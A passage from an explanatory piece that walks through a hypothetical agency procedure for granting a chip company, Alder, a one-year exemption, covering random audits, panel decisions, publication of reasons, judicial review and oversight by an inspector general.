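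By the end of the first week, the agency has also drawn an auditor at random from its approved list. The auditor gets a fixed fee from a fund that all applicants pay into, and knows that a second firm may repeat the count. The published criteria allow an exemption if no more than one in 1,000 of a company's chips is unaccounted for. The auditor finds four of Alder's 9,600 chips missing, so Alder passes.

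After 30 days, the panel recommends a one-year exemption, on condition that Alder reports its stock every quarter. The members sign the recommendation before any senior official sees it. The head of the agency, who has also declared any ties, can overrule them only in writing, with reasons, but in this case agrees.

After about six weeks, the agency publishes the decision with the criteria, the audit result, the names of those who decided, the fact that one official stepped aside, and the expiry date. It would also publish the reasons for a refusal, without the applicant's name. Alder's competitor Birch can request the same exemption on the same terms or ask a court to review the decision. The judge can read the confidential parts of the file in private. The inspector general checks a random sample of closed cases each year. If Alder wants to renew, a new panel will decide, using a year of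 stock reports.

Under this procedure, Alder and Birch would each get an answer in about six weeks, whoever came from their home towns.
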